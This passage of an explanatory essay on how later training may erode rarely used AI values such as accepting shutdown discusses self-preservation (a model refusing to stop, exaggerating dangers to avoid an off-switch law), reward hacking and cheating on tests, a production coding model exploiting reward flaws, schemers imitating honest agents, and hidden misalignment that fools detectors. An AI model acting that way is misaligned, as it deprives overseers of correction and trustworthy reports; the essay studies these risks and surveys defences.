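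This is a good objection to relying on stated principles alone. It is weaker against training on examples of the desired behaviour, because those examples can still correct the model in the situations they cover. But the behaviour might not generalise to new situations, and values the model rarely uses depend most on generalisation.

The argument is also very hard to test. Byrnes concedes that he and the commenter are discussing a vague, hypothetical system. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* acknowledges that Claude, an existing model, has kept a somewhat similar persona through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but its author doubts this will last.

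### Random drift

Byrnes's argument depends on an objective that pushes in a definite direction. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether accumulated random changes could cause misalignment without one. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed but unreliable tests.

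They compare alignment to the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in the pot is a very particular arrangement, and random motion spreads it out. Alignment may also be a very particular arrangement of a model's weights, which random changes would tend to disturb. A burner can keep the pot warm until its fuel runs out, and training may likewise stop selecting for alignment. For example, a language model trained against a fixed reward model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, such as by using words that happen to score well.

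Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in the analogy. Developers will correct misalignment they can see, so a drifting model has to end up with hidden misalignment, which is also a very particular arrangement. The hypothesis needs a reason why models would drift from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse. One possible reason, known as the counting argument, is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Clymer and colleagues know of no test of the argument's empirical claims.

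They also built two toy models. The first simulates 10,000 AI agents that differ in how likely they are to drift and how easily developers can detect the drift. Agents that drift quickly tend to be caught and removed. Those that remain drift more slowly, so alignment declines only logarithmically with the number of steps.

A short calculation explains the logarithm. Suppose an agent drifts with probability $p$ at each step, and that agents with small values of $p$ are as common as others. After $t$ steps, about $e^{-pt}$ of the agents with a given $p$ have not yet drifted, so the average probability among those remaining is

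$$\frac{\int_0^\infty p\,e^{-pt}\,dp}{\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}\,dp} = \frac1t.$$

Adding up $1/t$ over time gives a logarithm, so about as much drift occurs between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. When Clymer and colleagues changed the starting distribution of drift probabilities, the slowdown was weaker and more hidden misalignment built up before drift levelled off.

The second toy model trains four parameters by gradient descent, including the bias of a misalignment detector. Each time the detector flags a problem, the update makes the model more aligned but the detector a little less reliable. Misalignment can then accumulate undetected. This stops if training penalizes damage to the detector strongly enough, as it might if the detector relied on representations the model also needed for writing code.

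Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real models. They fine-tuned Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini and gave them choices between obeying the law and protecting themselves. In one, Google's model Gemma has to help its developer lobby against a law requiring off-switches for AI. It can give an honest technical assessment or exaggerate the dangers to protect its own freedom. Llama hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit steady drift, and the researchers could not explain the difference between the two models. The test is unusual because it comes close to measuring whether a model accepts shutdown, but the results were inconclusive.

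Clymer and colleagues conclude that the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, though it might describe more powerful systems better. One reason is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any training to be harmless or honest. If the hypothesis were true, this model would be especially likely to be coherently misaligned, yet its written reasoning looks mostly benign. The misbehaviour they had seen elsewhere mostly resembled characters from pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning had directly rewarded.

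Random drift would only weakly support premise 4. If misaligned goals far outnumber aligned ones, a model drifting at random could end up with almost any of them, and the drift itself gives no reason to expect a simple one. A commenter on the essay by Clymer and colleagues expected broken fine-tuning to return a model to base-model behaviour, with some incoherent misconduct but no new goals. The commenter added that if training on task completion produced coherent bad behaviour, that would be the ordinary result of rewarding the wrong goal rather than drift.

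### Goals that outlast a second stage of training

Much better evidence on what remains comes from a setting where researchers could choose every goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross, and the agent earned a reward for reaching the right one. Some agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps. Others did the same, then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. The main comparison covered 108 agents. The total was 298, including agents trained with irrelevant objects in the maze.

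The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had done nothing to settle most of these choices, so the agents could have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score and predicting the choice between $A$ and $B$ with

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B),$$

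where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The agents had fairly coherent preferences, even in situations they had never trained on.

Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't include them. In the main comparison, the first goal never appeared during the second stage, so its value went unused for 3 million steps. This is direct evidence against erosion through disuse, and some evidence against the idea that only the latest rewarded goal survives. Brown and Young fitted several models to the preferences of all 298 agents. Their best model predicted the preferred object 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a version that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored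 the order of the stages did almost as well as the best model, at 87%, although order had a clear effect in some cases where the two goals shared a feature.

Their model works much like the two-weight example. It gives each object a value that is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed target, $1/\tau$. If all values start at zero, training on goal $g$ gives another object $x$ the value

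$$V(x)=\frac1\tau\cdot\frac{x^{\top}Mg}{g^{\top}Mg},$$

where $x$ and $g$ are lists of ones and zeros showing which features each object has. The matrix $M$ describes how strongly learning about one feature affects another. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the target is about 1.43.

With the fitted matrix, later training on a black diamond lowers the value of a red cross only from 1.43 to 1.38, because the two objects have little in common. The formula has no term for disuse. Later training matters more when the goals share a feature. If the second goal is a red diamond, the value of red rises to 1.03, compared with 0.80 after training on the red diamond alone, while diamond reaches only 0.40 instead of 0.63. Red already provides part of the reward, so the agent has less to gain from learning about diamonds. Brown and Young also saw repeatedly rewarded features grow stronger and keep new values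 from forming in the agents themselves, which supports part of premise 4.

The study has considerable limits. The agents were small image networks, each trained with a single random seed for at most two stages. The first goal also got as much training as the second, whereas a model may learn to accept shutdown from a few dozen examples before a very long coding run.

### How starting points shape what reward strengthens

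Reward can strengthen only what a model actually does, so its habits at the start of reinforcement learning matter. Geodesic, a research group to which Young belongs, illustrates this with a toy model that chooses among three actions. Suppose two of them earn the same reward $r$, have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and beat the average reward $\bar r$. With exact gradient updates,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)(r-\bar r).$$

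If $p_1$ starts out larger, its lead keeps growing because the model tries that action more often, so reward strengthens it more often. When updates depend on small samples of behaviour, even chance differences in the first few steps can determine which action the model ends up favouring.

This changes one of the earlier predictions about the coding model. Suppose again that it passes tests honestly in 9% of attempts and by undetected cheating in 1%. The smallest change that produces a perfect score would keep that ratio, with cheating in 10% of attempts. Under Geodesic's equations, the ratio of honest passes to cheating rises instead, and by the time 99% of attempts succeed, only about 0.4% involve cheating. If cheating had been more common at the start, honest passes would have almost disappeared.

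Starting out mostly honest protects a model less if cheating works better. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of tasks honestly but can always succeed by cheating. If both habits are equally common at first, the model ends up cheating. If cheating is rare enough, the model learns to work honestly first, but it still ends up cheating with enough training. When these are the only two options and the probability of cheating, $\epsilon$, is small, that probability grows at a rate of about $0.4\epsilon^2$. Making cheating ten times rarer at the start therefore means it takes roughly ten times as long to become dominant, but doesn't prevent it. With small samples, a few early successes at cheating can make this happen much sooner.

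The same mathematics applies to motives. A model might repair programs because it wants to help the user or because it wants the reward. If both motives produce equally good repairs, training strengthens whichever was stronger at the start. Models with different motives then behave the same way until they face a situation where those motives lead to different actions.

In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, a commenter argued that selection could favour real honesty over pretence, because pretending takes effort and risks exposure. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable schemer could copy whatever works for an honest agent, so selection would at best favour neither. He assumed that nobody could inspect the AI's thoughts.

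Each of these models covers a single task and a handful of options, so Geodesic does not present them as proof that language models behave the same way. The group lists two relevant experiments it would like others to run. One would check whether a trait that does not affect the reward persists through reinforcement learning. The other would test a trait that appears only on tasks outside the training set, as acceptance of shutdown does in the running example.

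### Simple goals and often-rewarded goals

Premise 4 treats simpler goals and more often rewarded goals as the same, but they differed in Brown and Young's mazes. An agent trained to find red crosses got exactly as many rewards for red objects as for crosses. Colour is arguably the simpler feature, since a single pixel can show it, while recognising a shape takes many. Yet the agent came to prefer crosses much more strongly than red objects. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly.

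The deciding factor was salience, meaning how readily the network learned to use each feature. Neither reward counts nor a general preference for simplicity can explain the result. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black was the least, probably because the maze walls were also black. Image networks of this kind are known to favour shape, so a different network might have learned different goals from the same rewards.

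Coding raises the same problem. A model rewarded for a successful repair is rewarded for passing the tests, doing what the user asked and finishing the job together, so the number of rewards can't show which of these it has come to value. "Stop when the operator tells you to" is also a simple goal, but the coding run never rewards it. Cheating only when the checker won't notice is a fairly complicated goal, since it depends on knowing what the checker can detect, but it may earn more reward than plain honesty. If the model lost simple goals and developed complicated ones, that would be the opposite of what premise 4 predicts.

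It also depends on what "simple" means. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, the memorised table that replaced the general rule needed smaller weights, but it wasn't a simpler idea in the ordinary sense. Simplicity also doesn't obviously explain why plants replaced animals but elephants didn't replace cats in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Without a measure of simplicity that predicts such cases, we can't use premise 4 to tell in advance which goals will remain.

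### Simpler values through reflection

Values could also become simpler because a model thinks about them, rather than because training erodes them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. The result can be admirable, such as concern for a wider range of animals, or appalling, such as a willingness to kill everyone to end suffering.

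Several things might prompt such reflection. A model could notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless and decide that one matters more. It could change its view of what consciousness is and have to reconsider its concern for conscious beings. Developers may also invite reflection, as Anthropic does when it says it hopes Claude will examine its values and truly endorse them. If a model can store its conclusions in a lasting memory or in its weights, a single episode of reflection could affect everything it does afterwards. Some researchers disagree that models will reflect on their highest goals in this way.

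Systematization would produce the simpler goals that premise 4 predicts, but it happens through using values, whereas the erosion argument depends on values going unused. Unlike an eroded model, a model that had systematized its values should still be able to explain its old judgements and agree with most of them, departing from them mainly in unusual cases. The coding model might conclude, for example, that it had accepted shutdown only because stopping usually served its users, and then refuse to stop when it thought stopping would harm them. It would still remember what its developer taught it about shutdown, so practising ordinary shutdowns might not change that conclusion.

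### Bad behaviour that training adds

In emergent misalignment, training on narrowly bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Some good behaviour may fade too, but the main change is new bad behaviour. Reddy and colleagues' gradient comparisons for insecure code fit this description, since disuse would not explain why the updates point towards harmful answers on other subjects.

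A comparison with the base model can help separate erosion from new behavior added by later training. If erosion only removed what safety training had added, the model should behave roughly as it would have without that training. If it becomes more deceptive or hostile than its base version in the same situations, the later training must have added something. For a fair test, researchers would also need to train a copy of the base model on harmless examples in the same format, since base models often don't respond like assistants.

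The distinction affects what a developer should do. More examples of good behaviour could restore a value that has faded. But if a coding run is teaching the model to cheat and the habit is spreading, the developer also needs to find and remove the tasks that reward cheating.

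## Keeping rarely used values in the training data

Premise 5 is that ordinary training practice does not restore the values it erodes. Developers can try to prevent the loss by mixing in examples of the old behaviour, penalising changes to the weights it depends on, or leaving out the examples that disturb it most. The best of these remedies work well for refusals and have few drawbacks. Their effect on a value that nobody thought to include is much less clear.

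### Six remedies on one model

Alssum and colleagues compared six remedies on their safety-trained Llama-2-7B. Three of them use a small store of safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data. The last two columns give the share of test problems the model solved.

| Method | How it protects safety | Harmful requests answered after maths | After code | Maths solved | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
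| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | Keeps the model's token scores on stored examples close to the old ones | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | Trains on stored examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored examples | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
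| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's last internal state on the new data close to the old one | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | Merges the safety-trained and task-trained weights afterwards | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

The methods with stored examples kept the rate below 1% on both tasks and lowered skill by less than three points. They needed very few examples. In a harder test, where a tenth of the maths data was harmful, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the rate under dark experience replay only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

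Elastic weight consolidation did much worse. It barely protected safety during the maths run, and it more than halved the skill gained from the code run. This may be because the method protects the directions with the sharpest curvature, and safety training had flattened the curvature for refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. The penalty may therefore be weakest on some of the weights that refusals depend on.

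Bach and colleagues also had mixed results with this penalty when they trained three models on four tasks in a row. It cut the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1. On a broader set of attacks, Llama did slightly worse with the penalty. A KL penalty made almost no difference.

Learning without forgetting stores no safety examples and compares the old and new models only on the user's own data, so nobody has to say which values matter. However, the model can lose more skill with this method, which cut Mistral's maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%. On each of the three tasks, Alssum and colleagues report the same attack success rate for the method with and without harmful examples in the data, which may be a copying error.

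### What rehearsal preserves

Rehearsal can mean training a model on refusals that someone else wrote, or training it to match its own earlier outputs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two separately. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples of each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

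| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Tasks and written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Tasks and the model's old outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

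Written answers replaced Mistral's safety behaviour with a stricter one. On a harder set of harmless requests, the share that Mistral refused rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Holding the model to its old outputs kept it near its starting point, including its flaws. Alssum and colleagues got such low rates from the same technique because the model they were copying was already safe.

The two kinds of rehearsal also had different effects on the mechanism behind Llama's refusals. Removing a single direction from the original model's activations eliminated 69% of its refusals. After rehearsal of its old outputs the figure was 71%, but after training on written answers it was 6%. In that case Llama still refused harmful requests, apparently through a different mechanism. Developers who care why a model refuses therefore can't assume that rehearsal will keep it refusing for the same reason.

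Developers who lack the original safety data can have the model write its own. In *GR-SAP* (2026), Fang, Zhou and Chen prompted each model for safety-related questions, collected its answers, and made these questions and answers 10% of the new training data. On OLMo-2, whose original safety data is public, the self-written data worked about as well as the original. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 6.28% without self-written data and 5.91% with the model's unedited answers. It fell to 0.58% only when the researchers filtered the questions and rewrote the unsafe answers. Most of the improvement on Llama therefore came from new safety training rather than from rehearsing its existing behaviour.

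More rehearsal sometimes increased harmful answers. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of rehearsal data from 10% to 30% in Llama's maths run, harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They attribute this to noise in the extra data. The supply of rewritten hard cases, the most useful examples, may also have run short. Public safety data can be worse than none, since mixing in one well-known dataset raised Llama's average rate of harmful answers to 31.60%.

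These results all come from supervised training. In reinforcement learning, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that replaying a model's own earlier successes helped it retain solutions to maths and coding problems. Replay could protect skills during the coding run in the running example, but a run that never rewards accepting shutdown has no successful examples of that behaviour to replay.

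### Leaving out disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues tried to avoid the damage without any safety data. In each batch, their method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, measures the gradient of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median. Across the four tasks, this cut the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1, and from 16.6% to 6.0% on Qwen3.

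Part of the benefit came from training on fewer examples. Training on a random fifth of each batch lowered Llama's rate to 31.9%, nearly half of the improvement. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety better but lowered task performance by one or two points. Limiting the size of large updates hardly helped, so it matters which examples the model learns from. Computing the extra gradients made training take 1.5 times as long.

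The method preserved truthfulness as well as refusals. Scores on a truthfulness test were about three to four points higher than after plain fine-tuning, although nobody had set the method up to protect truthfulness. This is an advantage over rehearsal for values that developers haven't listed. But the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging only 11.5 tokens, and a coding run, which consists of long answers, may contain few such examples to remove. Selection can reduce further damage but cannot restore a value that has already weakened.

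### Rehearsing several values in turn

Most of these experiments protect one behaviour while the model learns an unrelated skill. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, instead taught Qwen2.5-7B six sets of preferences in sequence, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and measured how well it kept the earlier ones. Their method mixes stored examples from earlier sets into each new one. It then gives each pair of answers a weight that depends on how well the model already knows it:

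$$L = -(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r).$$

Here $r$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The weight in front of the logarithm is 0.25 when $\sigma(r)$ is 0.5, but only 0.01 when $\sigma(r)$ is 0.9. Training therefore puts little weight on preferences the model has kept and much more on those it has lost.

After each set, the method also keeps only the main directions of the weight change, which hold 90% of its squared size, and halves any part along the directions of earlier updates. Li and colleagues treat that part as conflicting with old values, but it could equally reinforce them, because the calculation ignores whether the new update points the same way as the old ones or the opposite way.

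Another model graded the answers. Under plain sequential training, scores on earlier sets fell by an average of 9.2 points by the end. Ordinary rehearsal reduced the fall to 6.7 points, while elastic weight consolidation increased it to 11.8. With *LifeAlign*, the scores rose by 1.3 points, and the final average of 57.4 matched the 57.0 of a model trained on all six sets together. Most of the gain came from cleaning up the weight changes, since scores fell by 4.5 points without that step.

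This is good evidence that a model can learn new values without losing old ones, at least when every value has its own dataset. However, the grades measure the quality of answers, not whether the model would act on a value when doing so made it perform worse at its task. Li and colleagues list the amount of computation and the dependence on stored data as problems for later work. The store also has a fixed size and discards its oldest examples when full, so over a long series of updates, the model would stop rehearsing the earliest values first.

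### How often a value needs exercise

A balance like the one for Byrnes's dilution argument, again meant only as an illustration, shows how often a value might need exercise. Let $m$ be the strength of a commitment, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Each training step removes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. With probability $p$, a step also includes an exercise of the commitment, which restores a fraction $\kappa$ of what is missing. The average change per step is

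$$-\varepsilon m + p\kappa(1-m),$$

which is zero when

$$m = \frac{p\kappa}{p\kappa+\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, one exercise in every 1,000 steps holds the commitment at 0.83, and one in every 100,000 holds it at 0.05. Keeping it at 0.99 requires an exercise in about one of every 50 steps.

The commitment averages 0.05 but varies widely over time. If the exercises come at regular intervals, each one brings the commitment back to 0.5, and it then fades with a timescale of 10,000 steps. It is below 0.05 more than three quarters of the time. A developer who tested the model just after an exercise would greatly overestimate how strong the commitment usually is.

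Published training curves could supply a value for $\varepsilon$. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3 on maths without rehearsal, its share of harmful answers on one test rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, but only to 22.9% by step 7,000. If the share of safe answers stands for $m$, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.00004 per step at first and about a tenth of that later. $\varepsilon$ was therefore not constant in this run, and a linear extrapolation from the early steps would have greatly overestimated the damage.

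In recovery experiments, ten examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, which suggests that $\kappa$ is high, at least while the behaviour is only suppressed. If longer training erases the behaviour, $\kappa$ should fall. The balance also assumes that more exercise always helps, which Fang and colleagues' results at 30% contradict, and that it never overshoots, which Mistral's refusals of harmless requests contradict.

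As in the dilution argument, a value that later training leaves alone needs no upkeep, because $\varepsilon$ is then zero.

### Values that nobody listed

Rehearsal needs examples, so developers can rehearse only the values they think to include and can create examples for. Shutdown is hard to simulate, but developers know to consider it. They may not think to include a commitment about a situation that has never arisen.

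Sensible choices about training data can worsen the erosion of rarely used values. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) uses a theoretical model of learning to calculate which training mix gives the best average performance in use. In that mix, rarer situations get a smaller share of the examples, and some get none. A developer who optimised a training mix this way would drop the rarest situations even if they mattered most, unless the calculation gave extra weight to situations with higher stakes.

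Tests that cover only ordinary tasks can also miss changes in a model's values. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, scores on code, summaries and science questions were much the same whether or not a model had begun refusing harmless requests in large numbers. Looking inside the model is not a reliable substitute for testing its refusals directly. After training with both kinds of rehearsal, Mistral's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the original, so it had hardly turned, yet the share of harmful requests the model answered had dropped from 52.1% to 7.1%.

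Rehearsing some values might protect related ones, and there is good evidence of this within refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado rehearsed requests from one dataset, and the benefit mostly carried over to three other sets of harmful requests. But refusals of harmless requests also increased, which suggests that the benefit carries over partly because requests look alike on the surface. A model that learns to decline whatever sounds dangerous may not learn anything that would make it accept shutdown.

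None of these studies rehearsed one value and then measured another that was left out of the rehearsal. *InstructReplay* (2026) used about ten thousand general instructions to preserve a model's behaviour while it learned new facts. Its tests resembled the rehearsed material, and it explicitly leaves open whether abilities absent from that material, such as safety behaviour, would survive.

Whether rehearsing some values also protects related ones should depend on how the values are lost. If fine-tuning on code suppresses several commitments through one shared shift, as happened to old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments, rehearsing a few could restore the rest, but if the updates damage each commitment separately, each needs its own examples. A developer could test which happens by rehearsing half of a list of commitments and checking the other half, ideally including some that resemble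 the rehearsed ones and some that don't. Until then, varied examples are probably the best choice, since variety was what reliably kept Xu and colleagues' models following an instruction they had not practised.

Character training might cover more situations at once, because a written constitution can mention ones that nobody has staged. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* describes an open method in which the model, after preference tuning, trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself. *Open Character Training* reports that the resulting traits withstand hostile prompts better than those from two alternative methods, with little effect on general abilities. This result does not show whether the traits would withstand further training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says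 that, as of 2026, the main trade-offs of character training are unknown.

Some remedies, such as learning without forgetting and selection by gradient size, don't need a list of values to protect. They keep the model near its starting point in general, so they may protect values nobody named. They protected refusals less well than the best rehearsal methods did, so a developer could reasonably use both.

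### Upkeep after release

All of this assumes that the developer controls the model's final training. Until now, safety training has usually come late, and the weights have stayed fixed after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this advantage disappears if a model keeps learning on the job. Its later updates come from whatever work people give it, and nobody has chosen that work with the model's values in mind. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the abstract of a 2025 keynote, notes that many alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model.

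A commercial system already works partly this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

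At that pace, a model could go through about 1,750 updates in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each update removed 0.1% of a commitment's strength. A test comparing one version with the next would probably miss the change, but after a year the commitment would have only 17% of its original strength. Slow losses like this would be much easier to see if each version were also compared with a fixed original.

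Learning from real use also involves some values that never come up in a laboratory coding run, because real users make dangerous requests and interrupt jobs. But this training may weaken those values, since users may reply angrily when the model refuses a request, and a reward based on user satisfaction would then penalize the refusal.

Jackson and colleagues give examples of how the model exploited flaws in its rewards. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, which the team noticed because it was tracking how often the model edited code. Developers would need a separate measurement to detect a growing reluctance to stop when told.

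The continual-learning essay proposes daily character training before each redeployment. It cites Jackson and colleagues for a similar protocol, but their post describes only the retraining cycle, without character training, and so does not test the proposal. The balance above gives a sound reason for the timing. With one exercise every 1,000 steps, always just before release, the commitment would have a strength of 0.91 when the model reaches users, compared with an average of 0.83 for exercises at random times.

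Daily sessions would still help only with what their examples or written principles cover. They would also have to keep up with whatever the model learns between sessions, which is hard to plan for when updates can make it arbitrarily different from the version its developers tested. The essay therefore favours limiting how much updates can change the model and storing memories in readable text that a developer can inspect and delete. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release models with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, but competition could change that if such models turn out to be much more capable.
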